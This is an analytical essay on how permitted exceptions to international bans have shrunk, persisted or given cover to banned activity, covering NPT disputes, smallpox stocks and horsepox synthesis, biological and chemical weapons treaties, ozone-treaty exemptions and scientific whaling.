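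In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China and Russia among the three opponents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Both can veto sanctions in the Security Council, so the report will probably have little effect. In 1977 Moscow helped Washington stop a South African nuclear test, and Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on that kind of cooperation.

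The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

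### Has the failure to disarm weakened the treaty?

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, blames the weapon states for much of the damage to the NPT. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), he writes that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting the treaty's disarmament obligations, and that for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the two largest arsenals. At the review conference, the five removed any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other passages that were dropped, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them not to assume that other states would keep their own commitments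 regardless.

The conference record gives this argument only limited support. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the meetings of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. That dispute did concern disarmament in one sense, since Arab states wanted the zone largely because of Israel's weapons. In 2022 the issue was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In 2026 the states without nuclear weapons might have accepted a draft with very little about disarmament in it, but nobody can be sure, because Viet never asked them to adopt it.

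Changes in the size of the arsenals don't fit the argument well either. If broken promises drove states out, they should have left while the arsenals were growing. But no member withdrew between 1970 and 1986, when the world's stock of warheads rose from under 40,000 to about 70,000. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after the United States and Russia had dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, and India and Pakistan tested their weapons in 1998, during the same decline. These governments were responding to particular enemies, and deeper American or Russian cuts would probably not have changed their minds.

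The treaty still has 191 members by the UN's count, which includes North Korea because the other members have never settled its status. But the number of members doesn't show how well the treaty is working, because a state can stop cooperating without leaving. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a bill in Iran's parliament that would require withdrawal, and lawmakers raised the idea again in August. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) doubt that Iran will withdraw. While Iran remains a member and restricts inspections, nobody can be certain what it intends. If it gave notice of withdrawal, Israel and the United States would have three months to decide whether to attack.

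The weapon states' failure to disarm has probably made it harder to strengthen the rules. Brazil, for example, has long refused to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that the weapon states should disarm before others accept new burdens. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The treaty's supporters have stayed in the NPT, which suggests that they are frustrated with the bargain but still value their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons.

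Doubts about American protection may be a greater danger, because that protection helped persuade some of the states most capable of building nuclear weapons not to do so. SIPRI describes worsening relations between the United States and its allies, and reports that Germany and other European states want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads in March 2026. A French guarantee could keep Germany from wanting its own bomb, but only if Germans believed that France would risk a nuclear attack on Paris to defend Berlin.

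## Why do two laboratories still hold the smallpox virus?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia, hold the only authorised stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Every other laboratory known to have the virus gave it up by the end of 1983. They gave it up much more readily than some governments have given up nuclear weapons programmes, mainly because they had little further use for it. The two licensed holders were supposed to destroy their stocks by the end of 1993, but they still have them and have had no deadline since 2002.

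Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) puts the toll for 1967 at 10 to 15 million cases and 2 million deaths. That year the World Health Organization (WHO) renewed its campaign of vaccination and surveillance. Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, has no animal host, so after the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, the only known virus was in laboratories.

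### From 75 laboratories to two

Seventy-five laboratories stored the smallpox virus in 1975, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, by two scientists at VECTOR (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022). WHO had no power to seize the samples, so it asked the laboratories to destroy them or send them to an approved laboratory.

An outbreak in England in the summer of 1978 showed the danger of keeping the virus. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died that September. She worked one floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered. Bedson killed himself during the outbreak. An official inquiry blamed the laboratory, but a court later acquitted the university of a safety offence. Nobody has established for certain how the virus reached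 Parker.

WHO had begun reducing the number of laboratories before the Birmingham accident, but the accident made it harder for those that refused to justify keeping the virus. Bedson was an experienced specialist in a rich country, so other directors could hardly claim that such accidents happened only to careless amateurs. Countries were also ending routine vaccination, so each year more people would have had no immunity to an escaped virus.

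According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), all known stocks were at the CDC and a research institute in Moscow by the end of 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union had both pressed for the eradication campaign, and probably neither would have accepted the other as the only holder.

In September 1994 the Russian authorities moved the Moscow stock to the VECTOR laboratory, which had worked on smallpox for the Soviet weapons programme, citing the danger of handling live virus in Moscow. WHO inspected the laboratory in 1995 and made it an official repository in 1997, about three years after the move.

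### What the two laboratories may do

Anyone who wants to study live variola must do it at one of the two laboratories and get WHO's permission first. A WHO advisory committee, set up in 1999, debates the proposals. WHO then refuses permission or grants it for a stated purpose and period. The researchers report their results at the committee's annual meeting. WHO approved ten continuing projects in 2018, according to its *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

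WHO's rules also cover the virus's DNA. Nobody may genetically engineer variola or try to produce live virus from DNA, and only the two repositories may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome. The advisory committee once proposed letting researchers insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help them test drugs, as The Scientist's *7 recommendations on smallpox* describes, but the present rules prohibit this.

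These rules are formally recommendations, and WHO relies on governments to write them into national law. Even so, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) points out that no other pathogen is under such restrictive global oversight.

### Inspections and the American withdrawal

In 2007 WHO's member states told it to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually visit after the annual shutdown and decontamination, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while scientists handle live virus. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

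WHO's inspection visits have often been late. Its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period in which the COVID-19 pandemic began and Russia invaded Ukraine. In September 2019, a gas explosion during repairs at VECTOR burned a worker. Russian officials said there was no dangerous biological material in the room, but no WHO team visited the site for another four years.

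Inspections have since returned to schedule. Inspectors visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reported that the CDC still met international standards and had no problems needing immediate correction, but asked for a plan to address weaker areas.

On 22 January 2026 the American government announced that its withdrawal from WHO was complete, in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). According to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026), the health department intended to deal with WHO only as much as it needed to finish withdrawing. Three months later the government let a WHO team into a maximum-security laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with that intention.

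WHO, however, still considered the United States a member state when its inspectors visited the CDC. WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It had given notice but still owed about $280 million. Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026) reports that WHO's director general repeated this condition on 29 April, the third day of the inspection. In May, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, a committee of member states agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid.

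Some experts had feared that the inspections would stop. In Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warns that the United States needed to belong to WHO if it wanted the Russian laboratory inspected. The United States probably kept admitting inspectors because it could hardly shut them out of Atlanta and still expect Russia to let them into VECTOR. The next inspections are due in late 2027 and spring 2028, by which time the United States may have lost its vote.

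Inspectors check how safely two known laboratories store and handle the virus, but they don't search for it anywhere else. American intelligence analysts think Russia probably keeps a hidden stock for military use, and a good report on VECTOR would not disprove this. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has inspected the CDC's laboratory twice, says the visits still keep the two sides talking and reduce suspicion.

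### How a temporary exception became lasting

At first, the scientists WHO consulted saw little reason to keep the virus. Before a meeting in 1986, a member of WHO's expert committee asked about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep it indefinitely. The committee decided that cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot infect anyone, would be enough to identify any suspected case in future. In 1990 it called for all stocks to be destroyed by the end of 1993, once scientists had recorded the virus's genetic sequence.

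The final decision belongs to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states.

| Year | Decision | Deadline for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Expert committee calls for destruction | December 1993 |
| 1996 | Assembly endorses destruction but leaves time for research | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Assembly allows temporary retention for further research | 2002 at the latest |
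| 2002 | Assembly extends retention | None |
| 2007 | Assembly orders a major review of the research and regular inspections | None |
| 2011 | Assembly reaffirms that the stocks should go once crucial research is finished | None |
| 2024 | Assembly endorses continued retention | None; next review by 2029 |

The change in 2002 mattered most because it let the laboratories keep the virus until the members agreed on a date to destroy it. Before then, the laboratories needed a new decision to keep it beyond a fixed date, so a disagreement among members threatened the stocks. The Assembly met that year months after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, when many governments feared that terrorists might use smallpox. Moss and Smith note that the Assembly has never revoked its 1996 recommendation to destroy the virus.

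The research goals also grew. In 1999 researchers were supposed to develop diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and better vaccines. By 2018 most of the advisory committee thought researchers needed no live virus for vaccines beyond the studies already approved, and members were divided on whether tests still required it. American regulators had just approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, but most of the committee still wanted to keep the virus to help develop a second drug that worked differently. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. WHO nevertheless reported in January 2024 that the committee considered live virus essential and did not expect researchers to develop further drugs in the short term.

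One reason for wanting more drugs was drug resistance. WHO told the 2025 Assembly that resistance to tecovirimat had emerged in rare cases of mpox, a related disease, when patients needed long treatment. But nobody has defined how many drugs would be enough, so supporters of keeping the virus can always argue that one more is needed.

The countries licensed to hold the virus have a stake in whether it is kept. Before the 2011 World Health Assembly, the American government wanted to keep the stocks for another five years, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, writing from the Russian repository, call destruction pointless. Governments without the virus have been more divided. At a meeting in January 2024, according to WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024), Thailand repeated its long-standing demand for destruction and said that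 as long as the stocks existed, the countries that wanted to keep them should pay to supply developing countries with cheap vaccines and treatments. The African member states welcomed further research but asked for regular inspections.

### Do scientists still need the live virus?

Researchers can't test smallpox drugs on patients because no one has the disease. They depend instead on laboratory experiments and on animals, which rarely develop anything like human smallpox. In 2021 CDC scientists reported that the smallpox virus could multiply in mice that carried part of a human immune system. The resulting illness differed from the human disease, but the mice might still be useful for testing drugs.

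*Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), a report by an expert panel of the American National Academies, concludes that some research with live variola "remains essential" for the foreseeable future. Related viruses can answer many questions, but the panel thinks researchers need variola itself to develop better animal models, find some kinds of drug targets and fully verify that treatments would work. The American government commissioned the study to inform its position at the 2024 Assembly, and the panel made no recommendation about destroying the virus. Its finding supports keeping the virus only if the expected medical benefit outweighs the risk of an accident, and weighing the two is partly a political judgement.

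Supporters of destruction emphasise the risk that the virus could escape. Nobody knows how large that risk is, but if each laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape over fifty years would be about one per cent. Inspectors have repeatedly judged both sites secure, but they have made scores of recommendations at the CDC on matters such as staff training, accident investigations and scientists' pressure suits.

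There is also a political argument for destroying the virus. *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, by Gronvall and Sell, begins with the false rumours Russia spread about secret weapons laboratories during its war in Ukraine. As long as two governments may lawfully keep variola, each can suspect the other of using its research as cover for weapons work. Destroying both stocks would remove that cover.

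Many supporters of research accept that the virus should eventually be destroyed. At the January 2024 meeting, the United States said it would agree to destruction once the world was ready for an outbreak and researchers no longer needed the stocks. The practical disagreement is over who decides when those conditions have been met. The Assembly currently decides by consensus, so the two holders can block a decision.

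### The vials at the National Institutes of Health

In 2014 a Food and Drug Administration researcher clearing out a storage unit at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington, found vials labelled as smallpox. WHO counts 16 vials that were labelled variola, the smallpox virus, or might have contained it. CDC scientists found live virus in six of them, including one strain that nobody had recorded before. They sequenced the samples, then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

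The vials had been there for decades, so the United States had unknowingly broken the arrangement for more than thirty years. WHO had relied on laboratories to declare what they held, which meant it missed samples that the laboratories themselves had forgotten. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991, although Iraq was deliberately hiding its work.

Destroying the stocks in Atlanta and Siberia would not have destroyed the NIH vials. Supporters of retention cite the vials to argue that other forgotten samples may exist and that the world needs drugs in case one escapes. But the six live samples also show that smallpox virus can survive for decades without maintenance, which is a reason to search old freezers whether or not the official stocks are destroyed.

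### Horsepox and the published genome

In January 2018 Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to variola. The team hoped to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine.

Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that publishing the work made smallpox easier to recreate and that the possible benefits did not justify doing so. The CDC has said it would have shared its horsepox sample, so the team may not have needed to make the virus. Evans sat on WHO's advisory committee, but according to Inglesby he did not ask for its approval, and the committee learned of the work only when it was complete.

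In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) reply that they had informed WHO of their research interests, obtained their university's approval and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They add that the work requires advanced training and facilities that few people have, and that capable experts would not need their paper as a guide. A published account can still save less experienced people from mistakes, even if the best experts would not need it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

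Both sides agree that synthesis makes guarding the stocks a less effective way to keep the virus out of other hands. The genetic sequences of about 50 variola samples are in public databases and can't be recalled, so a sufficiently skilled group might be able to make the virus without obtaining a sample from either laboratory.

The plan to destroy the virus added to the risk that someone could synthesize it, because the 1990 committee wanted a record of the genome before the stocks disappeared. Russian scientists completed the first full sequence in 1992. *Smallpox eradication*, by the activist network PHM, wrongly claims that destruction in 1996 would have prevented any risk of synthesis because nobody had yet sequenced the virus. To keep the information from spreading, governments would have had to restrict the sequence as well as the samples, but in the early 1990s few people expected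 anyone to be able to make the virus from its sequence.

The remaining obstacles to synthesizing the virus are the skill required and the screening of orders by DNA suppliers. Noyce and Evans write that companies check orders against the sequences of regulated pathogens and that this works well. But they report that the price of synthetic genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years, and that most biologists have never heard of WHO's rules on variola DNA. WHO inspects two laboratories, but someone could synthesize the virus in any country with the necessary expertise.

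### What exclusive possession is still worth

Apart from the forgotten NIH vials, the two laboratories have been the only known holders of the virus for 43 years. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978. If the American suspicions about Russia are correct, one of the licensed holders has been doing more with the virus than its licence allows, but there is no public evidence that any outsider has obtained it.

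Low demand for the virus explains much of the compliance with the ban. Variola has no commercial use apart from research on smallpox itself, and an army that released it could not keep it away from its own population. Few laboratories gave up anything they badly wanted, so their compliance is only weak evidence of how such a ban would work for something profitable.

Exclusive possession used to give the two holders much more control. In 1984 an outsider who wanted smallpox had to steal it, get it from an insider or find a lost sample. By 2018 an outsider could also try to synthesize it, though this was difficult. The ban on possession still matters because it keeps live virus out of hundreds of ordinary laboratories, where another accident like the one in Birmingham could happen. It also lets governments that make possession a crime, as Canada does, prosecute someone before anyone falls ill.

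Of the 75 laboratories that had variola in 1975, 73 gave it up, and their successors have not asked for it back. This is a partial exception to Noyce and Evans's overstated claim that all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over the centuries. But the National Academies' panel is probably right that destroying the last known stocks would no longer remove the threat of smallpox. The ability to synthesize the virus also weakens one argument for keeping them. The committee of 1986 hesitated to destroy the stocks because doing so might be irrevocable, but scientists could now probably recreate the virus if they needed it badly enough and WHO lifted its ban on doing so.

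## Do permitted exceptions shrink, grow or hide what was banned?

Some exemptions from a ban shrink to nothing, some stay much the same for decades, and some give cover to the banned activity. Makers of asthma inhalers used ozone-destroying gases until 2015 under permits that other countries reviewed. The Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned such weapons but allowed peaceful research with the same microbes. The outcome in each case depended heavily on who decided how much of the exempted material was needed.

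### Biological weapons behind civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its members could not give up the microbes along with the weapons, because doctors and vaccine makers need the microbes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore calls the ban "not absolute" in its overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The ban covers only types and quantities of biological agents that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes.

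Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government judges for itself what quantity of a biological agent is justified for peaceful purposes. The convention sets no maximum, and one would be of little use because laboratories can grow a large stock from a small sample. It also has no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

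In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. One of those sites, VECTOR, is now a smallpox repository. Biopreparat also made real vaccines and medicines, which made its civilian cover convincing.

Even senior scientists did not always know what they were working on. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he believed he was building a centre for basic research and learned its real purpose only once it was running. Officially, the laboratory developed vaccines and ways of protecting crops.

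The first strong sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western experts believed them. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to inspect it. Most of the victims were adult men, which was odd if whole families had eaten the meat. When American and Russian researchers mapped the cases in the early 1990s, they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

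Western governments learned much more from defectors. Pasechnik defected in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in autumn 1992, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the programme's history.

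The American and British governments confronted the Soviet government privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At VECTOR, a technician told a British visitor that scientists there were working with the smallpox virus, but senior staff then denied it. At that time the institute in Moscow was the only authorised Soviet holder of the virus.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. Russia agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories. Russian officials later went back to denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a 900-page study that could not establish why Soviet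 leaders wanted the weapons or whom they would have used them against.

Soviet work on biological weapons began decades before the treaty, so the exemption did not cause it. But the exemption meant that finding dangerous cultures in a Soviet laboratory did not prove a breach. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. The 1991 visits are some evidence against the claim that inspectors would miss cheats. The hosts had time to prepare and limited what the visitors could see, yet the visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

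### One tonne per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets numerical limits where the biological treaty left the matter to each government's judgement. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use (UK government, 2016). A country may have these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year.

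The rules also restrict where the work happens and the size of the equipment. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published in full on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country must do most of its production at a single small plant, where no vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and others may make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. The government must describe a new plant to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), at least 180 days before the plant starts work. Inspectors then visit and can install monitoring instruments. Only laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt from these duties.

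It is much easier for an inspector to measure a vessel or check a stock against the accounts than to judge whether a vaccine institute really needs its cultures. The ceiling of one tonne per member is also very low compared with the old arsenals. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and if all 193 held their full tonne, they would have less than 0.3 per cent of that. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

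Some governments had not declared everything. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The following March, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The treaty already outlawed any poison intended as a weapon, but Novichoks were not on its lists, so laboratories did not have to declare them. In 2019 the members amended the lists for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

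Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors later found traces of agents it had not declared, and OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after joining. The Assad government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 other sites in Syria might have been involved in the weapons programme.

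There is no public evidence that the poison in either country came from a permitted small plant. The cheating apparently took place outside the exemption, at sites that routine inspectors do not visit. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A one-tonne ceiling is also better suited to preventing chemical warfare than assassinations, which need very little poison.

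### Inhalers and strawberry plants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. After its deadline, a country could ask the other members to exempt particular "essential uses".

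Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers. APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* explains that in 1996 replacement inhalers were not yet available for all the patients who needed them. Members made a similar exemption for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored crops. The ban on most uses began in 2005 for rich countries and 2015 for developing ones.

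To get a critical-use exemption, a country had to request a tonnage for a specific purpose and year. Specialists from the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) checked whether the country had shown that it had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and sometimes recommended less than it requested. The members then decided together at their annual meeting. The tonnages below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* and TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

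| Year | CFCs exempted as essential (tonnes) | Methyl bromide exempted as critical (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2000 | 8,367 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2005 | 3,321 | About 16,050 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 3,572 |
| 2015 | 258 | 745 |
| 2020 | 0 | 83 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.85 |

The decline was uneven. Exempted CFCs rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010, and exempted methyl bromide rose from 484 tonnes in 2014 to 745 in 2015. The bans took effect in developing countries in 2010 and 2015 respectively, so users there needed exemptions too.

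Substitutes made it possible to phase out CFC inhalers. CFC use in inhalers fell from around 10,000 tonnes in 1997 to about 300 in 2013, according to the trade article *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015). Members also put pressure on slow countries, and in 2003 they told rich countries to name a date when they would stop requesting CFCs for inhalers containing only salbutamol, the most common asthma drug. Total exemptions fell by more than half between 2004 and 2005. The substitute gases do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and drug companies are now replacing them.

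The methyl bromide exemption was generous at first. The United States received more than half of the 2005 total, much of it for strawberry and tomato growers. The members needed an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to agree on the amounts. Twenty years later, only Canada still had an exemption, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The Canadian regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil in June 2025 (Farms.com, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025). No country applied for a critical-use exemption in 2026 (TEAP, 2026).

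### Fumigation without a limit

Methyl bromide also has an exemption that has barely shrunk. Exporters and port authorities use the gas on timber, fruit and grain to keep pests from traveling with the cargo. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, the members left this quarantine and pre-shipment use out of the controls in 1992 because they believed it had no alternatives. The exemption has no ceiling, expiry date or yearly review.

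Quarantine use stayed at about 10,000 tonnes a year for over 25 years, according to the North American Plant Protection Organization. The 2024 total was about 8,000 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). That is about 2,800 times Canada's last critical-use exemption.

Exporters cannot always choose another treatment, because the importing country may insist on methyl bromide. World trade in farm goods has also grown, so steady use may mean less gas per shipment. But some countries have cut their use sharply. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging in 2012–14 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat treatment. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by requiring fumigators to capture the gas, which made other treatments more competitive. However,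 some of the fumigation moved to India. For pre-shipment treatment, TEAP considers several alternatives safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective.

The quarantine exemption is also loosely defined. Only the United States counts treating nursery soil before planting as a quarantine use, and it reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009. TEAP believes the amount has since fallen but has no accurate figures. Canada had to ask the other members every year for a few tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery, while American nurseries could use the same gas with no international limit.

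Chemical companies have a far larger exemption for feedstock, the raw material they turn into other products. They made almost 596,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out substances in 2024, and 93 per cent was feedstock. Most feedstock turns into something else before it can reach the ozone layer, but some escapes, and outsiders find it hard to tell a leak from an illegal use. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates from about 12,000 air samples that the region was still releasing 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a common feedstock, more than a decade after the ban on its use as a solvent.

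### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check the total by measuring how much of each chemical is in the air. These measurements showed that someone was making CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast. The slowdown might have had an innocent cause, such as old foam leaking faster as people demolished buildings, or changing air currents carrying less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it.

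The team tested both explanations. Leaking foam could explain the measurements only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years, which seemed improbable. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, and changes in air currents alone could not reproduce that growth in the team's simulations. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with extra CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases common in eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, to 67,000, and that the likely cause was unreported production. They said changes in air currents might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

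Measurements from Hawaii were taken too far from Asia to show which country was responsible, so researchers turned to stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used wind models to work out where polluted air had come from. In 2019 they traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

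The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers. Rigby's *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* reports that global emissions fell rapidly in 2019. They soon returned to their pre-2013 level, and eastern China accounted for 60 per cent of the fall, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. Nobody knows where the rest of the fall took place, because the monitoring stations do not cover much of the world.

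The foam makers broke the ban outright, but the feedstock exemption probably made this easier, because manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, which Chinese factories could still lawfully produce. The extra emissions were unusually easy to detect because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and has no natural source. Even so, five years passed between the first extra emissions and their announcement. Methyl bromide is harder to track because the oceans also release it. TEAP cites research that found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of methyl bromide emissions in China whose source is still unknown.

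### Whaling for science

The whaling convention of 1946 lets any member give its own citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it chooses. The convention's other limits do not apply to these catches. Permit holders must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they can lawfully sell the meat.

Few countries made much use of the exemption for research whaling while commercial whaling was legal. Japan killed about 840 whales for research in the three decades before the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985–86 season. Japan filed an objection that would have exempted it from the moratorium, but withdrew it under American pressure. In 1987 it began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed about 6,800 minke whales in 18 years. Its next programme, from 2005, aimed to take about 850 minke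 whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

The commission's scientists could criticise the permits but not refuse them. In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, and in March 2014 the judges ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. They held that a government cannot decide for itself whether its whaling is for science. They accepted that the programme involved research in a broad sense, but found its design unreasonable for its stated aims. Japan had paid little attention to methods that did not kill whales. It had also caught far fewer whales than planned, and no humpbacks, without revising its goals. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could cite only two peer-reviewed papers.

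Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, but in late 2015 it returned with a redesigned programme for 333 minke whales a year. It had also withdrawn its consent for the court to hear disputes about marine life. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters.

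Japan's whalers killed fewer whales after the country left the International Whaling Commission. Its last research plans had allowed 637 a year in the Antarctic and the North Pacific, but its commercial limit for 2020 was 383. Japanese consumers were eating far less whale meat than their grandparents had, and the government subsidised the fleet. The scientific exemption had probably kept more ships at work than customers alone would have supported.

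### Why some exemptions shrank

| Exemption | Limit on quantity | Expiry | Who judges the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful work with biological agents | None | None | Each government |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | One tonne per country | None | Each government, within the limit |
| Essential uses of CFCs | Set for each year | End of the period granted | All members |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | Set for each year | Yearly | All members |
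| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | None | None | Each government |
| Scientific whaling | Set in the permit | Set in the permit | The government issuing the permit |

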